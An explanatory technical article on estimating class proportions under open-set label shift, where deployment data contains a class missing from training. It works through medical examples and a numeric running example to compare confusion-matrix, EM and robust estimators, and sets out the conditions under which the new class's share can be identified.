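# Estimating class shares when deployment data contains a class absent from training

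## The setting: known classes, a new class and unlabelled deployment data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, which it has learned from labelled examples. Once it is in use, some classes become more common and others rarer, and inputs may start to arrive that belong to none of them. Open-set label shift is a precisely defined version of this situation. The practical problem is to estimate, from unlabelled inputs, what fraction of the current cases belongs to each known class and what fraction is new.

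Aronis, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses*, describe ILI Tracker, a system that uses emergency department notes to estimate how many patients each day have influenza, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), human metapneumovirus, parainfluenza or something else. They trained it on visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from June 2010 to May 2014, then ran it retrospectively on the following twelve months. In late August 2014, children began arriving with unusually severe breathing trouble. The cause was very probably enterovirus D68, for which the system had no model. ILI Tracker gives each patient a probability for every disease on its list, and these add up to one, so each child with the new infection still added one patient to the total for the listed diseases. Before January, the system's RSV estimates differed widely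 from the laboratory-confirmed counts, and the new virus is one possible reason.

The list included a class for "other" visits, but patients with a new disease won't necessarily be assigned to it. Its training examples were 59,428 August visits by patients who had not been tested for the four viruses, and it represented things like injuries, heart trouble and diabetic emergencies. A catch-all of this kind is still a known class with its own typical inputs, and a wheezing child may well look more like an RSV patient than like most of the patients in it. A separate check, which looks for days when the listed diseases explain the patients badly, raised an alarm on August 25. The alarm was useful, but it doesn't show how many of the patients have the new disease.

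Subtracting last year's rates for the old diseases from this year's total will not answer that either, because those rates also change, sometimes as a result of the same event. Olsen, Winn and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Influenza and Other Respiratory Virus Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found influenza in only 0.2% of about 1.1 million US clinical specimens tested between October 2020 and May 2021. The share of RSV tests that were positive fell from 15.3% to 1.4% between early January and early April 2020. Part of that fall was probably seasonal, but the share then stayed below 1% through the next winter, when in earlier years it had peaked at between 12.5% and 16.7%. Anyone who assumed the old prevalences still held would have overestimated influenza and RSV cases and therefore underestimated cases of the new disease.

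The two changes were hard to tell apart when COVID-19 reached hospitals that used a widely used sepsis warning model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, and found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many. The new disease may have been triggering the model, but hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients and could have raised the rate by itself. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from each cause.

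### The definition

The training data are labelled examples of k known classes. The deployment data are unlabelled inputs that the system receives in use. Papers usually call the training data the source and the deployment data the target.

Label shift means that the shares of the classes change between training and deployment while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the share of patients who have it must have changed. The assumption rests on the direction of causation. Because diseases cause symptoms, an outbreak changes how many people are sick but not how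 the disease appears. The probability of disease given a symptom does change, since a cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia during an epidemic.

Lipton and colleagues also require the training data to contain examples of every class that occurs in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, drop that requirement, with the arrival of COVID-19 as their motivating case. In their definition, open-set label shift holds when

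- each known class has the same distribution of inputs in training and in deployment;
- the training data contain no examples of class k+1, the new class, while the deployment data may contain some;
- every known class has a share above zero in the training data.

The shares of the known classes in deployment can be anything, including zero. Writing q_1 … q_k for those shares and ν for the share of the new class, the distribution of deployment inputs is a mixture:

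p_deploy(x) = q_1 f_1(x) + … + q_k f_k(x) + ν f_new(x), with q_1 + … + q_k + ν = 1.

Here f_j(x) is the probability (for continuous inputs, the density) with which class j produces the input x. The formula describes drawing a class at random according to the shares, then drawing an input from that class. We can estimate the left-hand side from deployment data and f_1 … f_k from training data, but the shares and f_new remain unknown. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show that the two data sets alone do not determine the shares or f_new, so every estimate of ν requires a further assumption about the new class.

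The "new class" contains everything outside the known classes, so it may include more than one kind of thing. For a face-recognition door lock trained on the staff, it includes both visitors and intruders. ILI Tracker gave a second, weaker signal in late November 2014 that nobody has explained. If another unmodelled disease caused it, the two diseases form one new class over the year, and ν covers patients with either.

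The first condition matters most. For emergency department notes, it means that influenza patients had the same mix of symptoms in 2014 as in 2012, and that doctors recorded those symptoms in the same way. Aronis and colleagues acknowledge that they make this assumption and treat patient care and reporting as constant over time. A new record-keeping system could violate the condition even if the diseases stayed the same.

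### Two special cases

Setting ν = 0 gives ordinary label shift. Estimators built for that case assume there is no new class, so when there is one they count its members as belonging to known classes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, use the term "open-set label shift" only when a new class is present, as when a classifier of cats and dogs encounters monkeys. A definition that also allows ν = 0 suits monitoring better, because monitoring is usually meant partly to find out whether a new class has appeared.

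Setting k = 1 gives positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which the learner has labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives with everything else. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, cite medical records as a natural source of such data, because a record lists the diagnoses a patient has received, but a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. They write the mixture as α f₊(x) + (1 − α) f₋(x) and call α the class prior, so α is q_1 and 1 − α is ν. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, instead use α for the share of the new class. PU data can come from a single training set, in which some of the positives are labelled, or from a case-control scenario, in which the positives and the unlabelled cases are two separate samples. Someone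 with old training data and a new batch from deployment is in the case-control scenario. Most methods can handle both scenarios, but the formulas differ, and software written for one can give misleading results in the other. PU methods usually assume that the labelled positives are a random draw from all positives. Like the label-shift assumption here, this lets the labelled sample stand for the positives in the mixture.

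### Shares first, then individual cases

Garg and colleagues divide the problem into two tasks, estimating the shares q_1 … q_k and ν, and building a classifier that gives each deployment case one of k+1 labels, including "new". A public health office planning beds may need only the shares, while a doctor deciding whom to isolate needs the classifier.

The first task largely determines the second. Once the shares are known, the known part of the mixture can be subtracted, and what is left over belongs to the new class:

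f_new(x) = [p_deploy(x) − q_1 f_1(x) − … − q_k f_k(x)] / ν.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a case with input x belongs to known class j as q_j f_j(x) / p_deploy(x), and the probability that it is new as ν f_new(x) / p_deploy(x).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of deployment patients show a certain combination of symptoms. In the training records, 5% of patients with disease 1 and 1% of patients with disease 2 show it. Disease 1 makes up 40% of the deployment cases, disease 2 50%, and the new disease 10%. Patients who have disease 1 and show the combination are then 0.40 × 5% = 2% of all deployment patients, and those with disease 2 are 0.50 × 1% = 0.5%. That leaves 1.5% for the new disease, so a patient with these symptoms has it with probability 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Dividing the 1.5% by the new disease's share, ν, shows that 15% of new cases have the combination. Errors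 in the estimated shares change the patient's estimated probability. If disease 1 were wrongly put at 45% and the new disease at 5%, the remainder would be 1.25% and the estimated probability about 31%.

The argument is exact only when the distributions are known. With real data, nobody can reliably estimate f_j(x) for a whole X-ray image, so practitioners train a classifier to approximate these probabilities. The estimated share is still useful with a classifier. Many methods that don't use an estimated share call a case new when the classifier's confidence falls below a cut-off fixed in advance, and Garg and colleagues point out that a single cut-off may not suit different data sets or different sizes of the new class.

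Out-of-distribution detection and general open-set domain adaptation are similar problems. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how unusual it is compared with the training data, without an unlabelled deployment sample containing the new class to learn from. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied what changes when such a sample is available. General open-set domain adaptation does use the deployment sample, but most of its methods do not specify how the known classes may have shifted. Chaudhari and colleagues also note that researchers typically test these methods on a narrow range of changes, such as from photographs to sketches.

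### The confusion matrix and a running example

Whole inputs are hard to work with, so much of the literature uses the classifier's outputs instead. This work relies on the confusion matrix C, whose column j gives the probability of each predicted label when the true class is j. The columns can be measured on labelled examples held out from training.

Those columns remain valid in deployment, which makes the table useful. Lipton and colleagues give the short proof. The classifier is a fixed function of the input, so if the inputs of class j have the same distribution as before, the predicted labels for class j do too. This applies to the table of rates within each true class. A table of raw counts changes whenever the shares change, even if the classifier's behaviour on each class stays the same.

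The running example has two known classes, A and B, which represent two established diseases. The classifier correctly labels 90% of A cases and 80% of B cases. A new disease makes up a fifth of the deployment data. Since the classifier can only output A or B, it labels every case of the new disease as one of them.

| | True class A | True class B | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted A | 90% | 20% | 30% |
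| Predicted B | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Share of deployment data | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Someone monitoring this system can measure the predicted-label rates for A and B from labelled cases, and can count how often each predicted label occurs in deployment. They want to know the values in the bottom row. They also don't know the predicted-label rates for the new class, because they have no cases they know to be new.

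## How closed-set estimators count new cases as known ones

Counting predicted labels gives a poor estimate of the class shares even when there is no new disease, because the classifier makes mistakes. If 10% of patients had disease A and 90% had disease B, the classifier in the running example would label 27% of all patients A, because it mislabels a fifth of the B patients. Closed-set estimators correct for such mistakes, and they can be accurate when every deployment case belongs to a known class. When there is a new class, they count its cases as members of the known classes, and the resulting estimate usually looks just as plausible.

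### Correcting the counts with the confusion matrix

Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, needs only the classifier's confusion matrix and its predictions on the deployment data. Let μ be the distribution of predicted labels in deployment, so that μ_A is the fraction of cases the classifier labels A. If every case is either A or B, then

μ_A = 0.9 q_A + 0.2 q_B

μ_B = 0.1 q_A + 0.8 q_B

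or, for any number of classes, μ = Cq. The person monitoring the system knows C and μ and solves for q, which gives the estimate C⁻¹μ. With two classes this is easy to do by hand. Since q_B = 1 − q_A, the estimated share of A is (μ_A − 0.2)/0.7. For the population above, where the classifier labels 27% of patients A, the formula gives 0.07/0.7, or 10%, which is correct.

The classifier can be inaccurate as long as C is invertible, which for two classes means that the classifier gives the label A to A cases and B cases at different rates. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists were already using a similar correction in the 1960s. Their own contributions include a proof that the estimate converges to the true shares as both samples grow, and bounds on its error. These results assume label shift, an invertible C, and training examples of every class that occurs in deployment.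 Held-out labelled cases are enough to check whether C is invertible, but checking the last assumption would require labels for the deployment cases, which nobody has.

### Where the new cases go

Now let the deployment data contain a new class with share ν, and let c_new be the column of its predicted-label rates, which in the running example are 30% A and 70% B. The predicted labels then have the distribution

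μ = Cq + ν c_new.

The method still multiplies μ by C⁻¹, so it returns

C⁻¹μ = q + ν C⁻¹c_new.

The second term is the error. The estimated shares always add up to one, so their total cannot reveal it. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) gives a short proof. Every case gets exactly one predicted label, so each column of C adds up to one. In symbols, 1ᵀC = 1ᵀ, where 1ᵀ is a row of ones and multiplying a column by it adds up the entries. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right gives 1ᵀ = 1ᵀC⁻¹, so multiplying a column by C⁻¹ leaves its total unchanged. The entries of μ add up to one, so the estimated shares do too. The true shares of the known classes add up to only 1 − ν, so the entries of the error term add up to ν.

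The estimate also leaves no residual. The system has k equations and k unknowns, so the solution reproduces the observed μ exactly. The predicted-label counts therefore match those the estimate implies, however large the new class is.

In the running example,

μ_A = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.57,

and μ_B is 0.43. The estimated share of A is (0.57 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 52.9%, and that of B is 47.1%. The true shares are 50% and 30%. The figure for A is nearly right, but B appears 57% more common than it is, and a hospital that planned its B treatment from this estimate would prepare for almost 16 patients for every 10 who came.

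The method counts most of the new cases as B, although the classifier labels 30% of them A. In a group with one A patient for every six B patients, the classifier would also label 30% of the patients as A (0.9 × 1/7 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.3), so the method counts the new patients as if they were such a group. This adds 2.9 percentage points to the estimated share of A and 17.1 to that of B. The corrected estimate for B is therefore 47.1%, which is further from the true 30% than the 43% given by the plain count of predicted labels.

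With 10,000 deployment cases and an exactly known C, the usual 95% confidence interval for B would run from about 45.8% to 48.5%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so more data would just narrow it around the wrong value.

The estimate also gets the balance between the known diseases wrong. Among patients who have A or B, 62.5% have A and 37.5% have B, and the estimate misses both figures by 9.6 points. This error equals ν times the difference between the proportions in which the method divides the new cases between A and B (here 14.3% and 85.7%) and the true proportions among the known cases. The error is zero only if the two sets of proportions match.

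### Maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and keeping only the predicted label discards information. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker use the probabilities to find the class shares that make the observed deployment inputs most likely. They use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which improves an estimate by repeating two steps.

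Let t_j be the share of class j in the training data, g_j(x) the classifier's probability for class j given input x, and r_j the current estimate of its share in the deployment data, which starts at t_j.

1. For each deployment case, multiply each g_j(x) by r_j/t_j, then divide the results by their total so that they add up to one.
2. Average these adjusted probabilities over all deployment cases, and use the averages as the new r_j.

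Suppose the training data were half A and half B, the current estimate is 60% A and 40% B, and the classifier gives a patient a 40% probability of A and a 60% probability of B. The adjustment multiplies the probability of A by 0.6/0.5 and the probability of B by 0.4/0.5. Both products are 0.48, so the patient counts as half a case of each disease.

Because of the division in step 1, a patient with the new disease still adds one case to the known diseases' combined count, as in ILI Tracker. Later rounds can only change how that case is split among those diseases.

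Patients with a new disease may have symptoms that are very improbable under every known one, so one might expect the likelihood to expose them. It does not, because of the way the likelihood factors. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the training population, Bayes' rule gives f_j(x) = g_j(x) p_train(x)/t_j, where p_train(x) is the overall probability of input x in the training data. The probability of x under candidate shares r_1 … r_k is therefore

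r_1 f_1(x) + … + r_k f_k(x) = p_train(x) × [(r_1/t_1) g_1(x) + … + (r_k/t_k) g_k(x)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the term with p_train(x) is then a constant that has no effect on which shares fit best. Ignoring this term avoids the difficult task of estimating p_train(x), but it also removes the factor that would be tiny for an unfamiliar input. Two patients with the same classifier output have the same influence on the estimate, even if one is typical of the training records and the other resembles nobody in them. Adding a term for the new class to the EM algorithm would require some way to judge how likely x is under that class, such as a set of reference outliers.

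With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the mixture of known classes closest to the deployment distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over deployment inputs of log[p_deploy(x)/mixture(x)]. If all the cases come from known classes, the best mixture fits perfectly and its shares are the true ones. If there is a new class, the best mixture may fit badly, but the algorithm still returns its shares. When the known classes could never produce some of the new inputs, the divergence is infinite for every choice of shares. Even then, the software runs without an error, because it never calculates the training density p_train(x) and a neural network outputs probabilities for any input.

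When every class is known, EM can be more accurate than confusion-matrix methods. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data with two equally common classes, then changed the share of one class to 10%. EM estimated it at 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Garg and colleagues found that the mean squared error of maximum likelihood could be two to ten times lower than that of confusion-matrix methods. They attribute the difference to the detail in the classifier's probabilities, provided the classifier is calibrated. Roughly, this means that 70% of the training cases it gives a 70% probability of A really are A. An analyst can calibrate a classifier on held-out training data, but those data contain no new cases. In the running example, EM applied to the predicted labels alone gives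 the same 52.9% and 47.1% as before, because that mixture fits the labels perfectly.

### When a new class leaves a trace

A new class can produce a negative estimated share. In the running example, the confusion-matrix formula (μ_A − 0.2)/0.7 gives a value between zero and one whenever the classifier labels between 20% and 90% of cases as A. The observed 57% is well inside that range, so neither share is negative. With more classes, a negative share appears when no mixture of the columns of C produces μ. This requires the classifier to label the new class in proportions that no mixture of known classes would produce. The new class must also be common enough, or some known class rare enough, for an estimated share to fall below zero.

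Suppose the classifier labelled every new patient B, even though it gives that label to only 80% of patients who have disease B. The estimates would be 44.3% for A and 55.7% for B. These still look plausible, but the estimate for A is below its true share of 50%, so a closed-set estimate is not a safe upper limit on the share of a known class. With a fifth of the patients new, the estimate for A would become negative only if A's true share were below about 5.7%.

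Even a negative share is weak evidence of a new class, because sampling error can make a rare class's estimated share negative. Dussap and colleagues report that the confusion-matrix method often returned negative shares in their experiments, which they attribute to small classes. They used a version that allows only shares of zero or more, which gave slightly better results but also removed the negative values that might have prompted someone to investigate. EM never produces negative shares.

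Another possible trace is a poor fit, which can appear if the analyst records more output categories than there are classes. Suppose we split the cases labelled A in the running example according to how confident the classifier was:

| Classifier output | True class A | True class B | New class | All deployment cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high confidence | 80% | 5% | 5% | 42.5% |
| A, low confidence | 10% | 15% | 25% | 14.5% |
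| B | 10% | 80% | 70% | 43.0% |

If every patient had either A or B, the three rows of the last column would imply that 50%, 10% and 52.9% of patients had A, respectively. No single mixture fits all three. The maximum likelihood estimate is 51.0% A and 49.0% B, which would put about 12.5% of cases in the low-confidence row, compared with the 14.5% observed. A two-point gap would almost never arise by chance with 10,000 patients, but it easily could with 300.

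A gap like this shows that the deployment data are not a mixture of A and B as they appear in the training data, but the cause may be a change in the appearance of A or B rather than a new disease. The size of the gap is also not a reliable estimate of ν. Here the gap is two percentage points, while the new class makes up 20% of the deployment data. Some new classes leave no gap. If the rates for the new disease were 15.7%, 14.3% and 70%, they would match those of a group with one A patient for every six B patients, and a mixture of A and B would fit the deployment data perfectly. Recording more output categories makes such a coincidence less likely but cannot rule it out.

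Standard tests for label shift do not solve the problem, because they also assume that every class is known. Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of predicted labels in training and deployment. Saerens and colleagues test whether EM's estimated shares fit the new data significantly better than the training shares do. In either test, a new class can look like a change in the known classes' shares, or like no change at all. If the training population had been 52.9% A and 47.1% B, the classifier would have labelled 57% of it A, the same share as in deployment. Comparing predicted labels would then show no difference, although a fifth of the patients in deployment had a disease absent from the training data.

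### An experiment with one class withheld

Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, measured how closed-set estimates get worse as the new class grows. They took five data sets with three to seven classes each, removed the largest class from the training data, and varied its share of the test data from 1% to 99%. As that share grew, the other classes shrank in proportion and the test set stayed the same size. They repeated this for ten random rearrangements of each data set.

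Sanderson and Scott tested three closed-set methods: an EM algorithm, a method that matches estimated densities, and a plain count of predicted labels. None of these can report a new class, so they entered zero for its share. They measured the ℓ1 error, which is the sum over all classes of the absolute difference between the estimated and true shares. Averaged over the data sets, the error of the closed-set methods rose linearly with the share of the withheld class. Sanderson and Scott's own estimator, which allows for a new class, did not show this pattern.

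Part of the rise follows directly from leaving out the new class. A closed-set method reports zero for that class, which adds its true share, ν, to the ℓ1 error. The estimates for the known classes sum to 1 instead of 1 − ν, so their errors add at least another ν. The total is therefore at least 2ν, and it equals 2ν when no known class is underestimated. This is the case in the running example, where the errors are 0.029 for A, 0.171 for B and 0.2 for the new class, for a total of 0.4. Assigning all the new patients to A would give the same ℓ1 error, though the consequences for a hospital could be very different.

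The experiment confirms that the damage occurs on ordinary data, but the straight line is little help in judging which closed-set method performs best. That comparison depends on how well each method recovered the proportions among the known classes, and the ℓ1 error combines this with the error that no closed-set method can avoid.

In the same study, when the training data included every class, the average error on these five data sets was 0.098 for EM and 0.097 for the plain count, compared with 0.143 for the estimator that allows for a new class. Someone who is confident that no new class has appeared might therefore still prefer a closed-set method.

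### Estimators that treat the new class as contamination

Some researchers allow for unknown cases in the deployment data and try to keep them from distorting the estimates for the known classes. Statisticians call these unknown cases contamination, and they call an estimator robust if contamination has little effect on its estimates.

Dussap and colleagues study a family of methods they call distribution feature matching. The analyst turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and averages the features within each known class and over the deployment data. The estimated shares are the weights that bring the weighted average of the class averages closest to the deployment average. If the features record only which label the classifier predicted, the class averages are the columns of C, and the method is black-box shift estimation with negative shares ruled out.

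To allow for a new class, they use a "soft" version, in which the known shares may add up to less than one. It targets the absolute shares q_1 … q_k, so in the running example the right answer is 50% and 30%. Their guarantee is that, with a probability the analyst chooses, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true shares is at most

(1/√λ) × [3ε_n + ε_m + √(2ν ε_n ‖φ_new‖) + ‖projection of φ_new‖].

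Here φ_new is the average feature vector of the new class, and λ is larger when the known classes have more distinct features. The quantities ε_n and ε_m reflect sampling error in the training and deployment data. With enough data, the first three terms in the brackets vanish, leaving only the length of the part of φ_new that a weighted combination of the known classes' feature vectors can reproduce. If φ_new is at right angles to all of those vectors, this length is zero, and the new class causes no error that persists as the data grows.

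The choice of features therefore matters a great deal. With predicted labels as features, the soft version gives the same 52.9% and 47.1% in the running example, because those shares already fit perfectly and there is no reason to choose a total below one. With the three output categories from the table above, it does only slightly better:

| Method | A | B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
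| Count of predicted labels | 57.0% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Confusion-matrix method | 52.9% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Maximum likelihood, three categories | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Soft matching, three categories | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% |

The part left over can be far smaller than ν. Here it is 1.6%, although the new class makes up 20%, because the new patients' outputs look so much like those of B patients that the method counts nearly all of them as B. If the new patients had all fallen into a separate category that A and B patients never reach, soft matching would have given exactly 50% and 30%, leaving 20%. Nobody can tell from the estimate alone which situation they are in, because calculating the last term of the bound requires φ_new.

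Dussap and colleagues get closer to the favourable situation by using features based on a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls quickly with distance. Classes that lie far apart then have feature vectors almost at right angles. In their simulations with five known classes, unknown cases made up to 30% of the data. The soft Gaussian method clearly beat the alternatives when these cases formed a distant cluster or were spread evenly over the whole range. It lost that advantage when the unknown cases formed a cluster in the middle of the known classes.

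Another test used measurements of human immune cells from seven laboratories, withholding one cell type at a time from the training data. On average, the withheld types made up between 1.2% and 24.1% of the cells. The soft Gaussian method was again the most robust, especially when the withheld type was common. This is good evidence that suitable features can protect estimates of the known types' shares on real data, at least when the new type is different enough from the others. The experiment does not establish that the remainder reliably estimates the new type's share.

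Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a guarantee that holds whatever the new class looks like. It covers a family of robust estimators that includes maximum likelihood, and hence the shares that EM computes. Its target is different: the known shares rescaled to add up to one, q_j/(1 − ν), which are 62.5% and 37.5% in the running example. If the class distributions are known exactly, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

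κ × (ℓ1 error)² ≤ ν + [k log(m/k) + ξ]/m,

where m is the number of deployment cases and κ is a constant that depends on how well separated the known classes are. With enough data only ν remains on the right-hand side, so the limit on the error grows with the square root of ν.

This is reassuring only when the new class is very small. Lecestre notes that performance is about as good as without contamination when ν is small compared with k log(m/k)/m. For two classes and 1,000 deployment cases, that quantity is about 1.2%, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The constants in the proof are also so large that, even with perfectly separated classes and unlimited data, the bound allows an ℓ1 error of 2, the largest possible, once ν passes about 0.17%. Actual errors can be far smaller. In the running example, where ν is 20%, the confusion-matrix method's error for the same target is about 0.19,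 but the theorem provides no useful limit for a new class of that size.

Lecestre does not aim to estimate ν, and the rescaled shares contain no information about it. A hospital where 50% of patients have A, 30% have B and 20% have something new has the same rescaled shares, 62.5% and 37.5%, as one where the figures are 25%, 15% and 60%.

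## When the new-class share can be recovered from the data

To estimate ν, someone has to decide how many of the deployment cases the known classes account for, and the data leave part of that decision open. In the running example, 50% of patients have A, 30% have B and 20% have the new disease. Suppose we picked a tenth of the A patients and a tenth of the B patients at random and called them new. The shares would become 45%, 27% and 28%, and the enlarged new class would have the distribution

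(0.05 f_A + 0.03 f_B + 0.20 f_new) / 0.28.

The patients are the same as before, so the deployment distribution is unchanged. Those we still call A are a random nine-tenths of the original A patients, so they still match the A cases in the training records. The classifier would label 39.6% of the enlarged new class as A, compared with 30% of the original one, but nobody would notice because nobody has measured that rate.

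Blanchard and colleagues point out that this relabelling can continue until every patient counts as new. Therefore, no amount of data can rule out ν = 100%. Researchers usually settle on one answer by giving the known classes as large a share as the data allow and calling the rest new. This is correct only if the new class meets a certain condition.

### Irreducibility

With one known class, the deployment distribution is p_deploy = q f_1 + ν f_new, where q = 1 − ν. The new class is irreducible with respect to the known class if f_new does not contain a portion of f_1, meaning that no γ above zero and probability distribution r satisfy f_new = γ f_1 + (1 − γ) r. Blanchard and colleagues introduced this condition and called such a new class a "proper novelty distribution". Sanderson and Scott use the now-standard term, "irreducible".

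A short argument shows why it works. A share a is admissible for the known class if subtracting a f_1(x) from p_deploy(x) never leaves a negative number. This means that a can be at most p_deploy(x)/f_1(x) for every input x that the known class produces. The largest admissible share is therefore the infimum of this ratio, the lowest value that it reaches or approaches:

q_max = inf p_deploy(x)/f_1(x).

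Replacing p_deploy by q f_1 + ν f_new gives

q_max = q + νβ, where β = inf f_new(x)/f_1(x).

By the same reasoning, β is the largest portion of the known class that f_new contains. Under irreducibility, β is zero, so q_max equals the true share q.

The two classes may still overlap. Suppose a test score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the known class, and with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in the new one. Both classes can produce any score, but the ratio f_new/f_1 approaches zero as scores fall, so β is zero. If the new class had a standard deviation of 2, it would produce enough low scores to keep the ratio from falling below about 0.11, and irreducibility would fail.

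Many methods make a stronger assumption than irreducibility. They assume an anchor region, which is a set of inputs that the known class sometimes produces and the new class never does. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) still calls this the standard condition. The example with equal standard deviations is irreducible but has no anchor region. When only finitely many inputs are possible, the two conditions are equivalent, because the ratio reaches its lowest value at one of those inputs.

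### Reading the estimate as a lower bound

When irreducibility fails, the smallest new-class share that fits the data is ν(1 − β), which is below the true ν. Suppose a quarter of the new patients in the running example look exactly like B patients, perhaps because they have a mild form of the disease. The deployment distribution is then

0.50 f_A + 0.30 f_B + 0.20 (0.25 f_B + 0.75 r) = 0.50 f_A + 0.35 f_B + 0.15 r,

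where r is the distribution of the other new patients. Even a perfect method with unlimited data would report 35% B and 15% new. The true figure of 20% fits the data equally well, as does any higher one, so "at least 15%" is all the data can support.

With finite samples, the lower bound needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose there is one known class, and a set of inputs contains 20% of its training cases but only 16% of the deployment cases. If these percentages are exact, the known class can make up at most 16/20 of the deployment data, so ν is at least 20%. If each could be off by one point, the bound falls to 1 − 17/19, or about 10.5%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind holds with a chosen probability whatever the two distributions are. The margin has to cover every set of inputs the analyst tried, because they will report the highest bound. A bound above zero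 is also evidence that a new class is present, provided the known class has not changed.

The bound depends on what the analyst records about each case. In the running example, the predicted labels are compatible with there being no new class. With the three output categories from the previous section, at least 2.4% of patients must be new, because the known classes cannot account for more cases in any category than it contains and so can make up at most 50.2% and 47.5% of patients. Even if irreducibility holds for the full records, it can fail for the classifier's outputs.

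### Conditions for several known classes

With several known classes, the analyst must separate them from each other as well as from the new class. Garg and colleagues study when this is possible, mostly for cases with finitely many possible inputs.

Their necessary condition, weak positivity, applies when every class has a share above zero. It requires a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes are linearly independent, meaning that no known class's probabilities there are a weighted combination of the others'. With two known classes, A and B, this means that they must not produce those inputs in the same proportions. If they did, we could raise A's share and lower B's without any visible effect on those inputs, and small changes in the new class's distribution would hide the effect everywhere else.

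A classifier that outputs only k predicted labels cannot meet this condition. Telling k classes apart requires at least k outputs that the new class never receives, so no output would be left for the new class.

Weak positivity is not sufficient, because the analyst does not know which inputs the new class avoids. Garg and colleagues show this with five possible inputs and two known classes. The last two columns give two versions of the new class, and both fit the data:

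| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Deployment data | New class if ν = 40% | New class if ν = 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.75% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.65% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.25% | 98.39% |

If the new class never occurs with inputs 3 and 4, classes 1 and 2 each have a 30% share. If it never occurs with inputs 1 and 2, class 1 has 19% and class 2 has 50%. Both solutions satisfy weak positivity, and they differ most on class 2, even though we have labelled examples of it. The lower bound still holds. Input 2 makes up 30% of each known class and 20.7% of the deployment data, so the known classes together cannot exceed 69%, and ν must be at least 31%.

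Strong positivity removes the ambiguity. Every known class must have an anchor region of its own, consisting of inputs that neither the new class nor any other known class produces. Here is an invented case with the shares of the running example:

| Symptom pattern | A | B | New class | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 32% |
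| 4 | 20% | 30% | 70% | 33% |

To find each known class's share, the analyst divides each entry in the deployment column by the matching entry in that class's column and takes the smallest ratio. For A, the ratios are 20/40, 32/40 and 33/20, so its share is 50%. For B, the smallest ratio is 15/50, so its share is 30%, which leaves 20% for the new class. The analyst needs to know that anchor regions exist, but not where they are.

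Sanderson and Scott had already proposed a very similar condition and argued that it is often reasonable. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, each digit has some clear examples that nobody could mistake for another digit. Labelled data can support that argument for the known classes, but they cannot show that the new class avoids those examples. A new disease might well resemble a textbook case of B. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that strong positivity is no longer enough if the known classes may also change in appearance.

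Separability is the other sufficient condition. The known classes may overlap everywhere, as long as they are linearly independent and the new class never produces an input that any of them can produce:

| Symptom pattern | A | B | New class | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The inputs to use are the ones the known classes produce, so the analyst can find them from the training data. Solving 0.7 q_A + 0.2 q_B = 0.41 and 0.3 q_A + 0.8 q_B = 0.39 gives shares of 50% for A and 30% for B. Neither class has an anchor region, so taking the smallest ratio would give 58.6% for A and 48.8% for B, an impossible total of more than 100%. The analyst therefore has to choose a method that matches the condition that holds.

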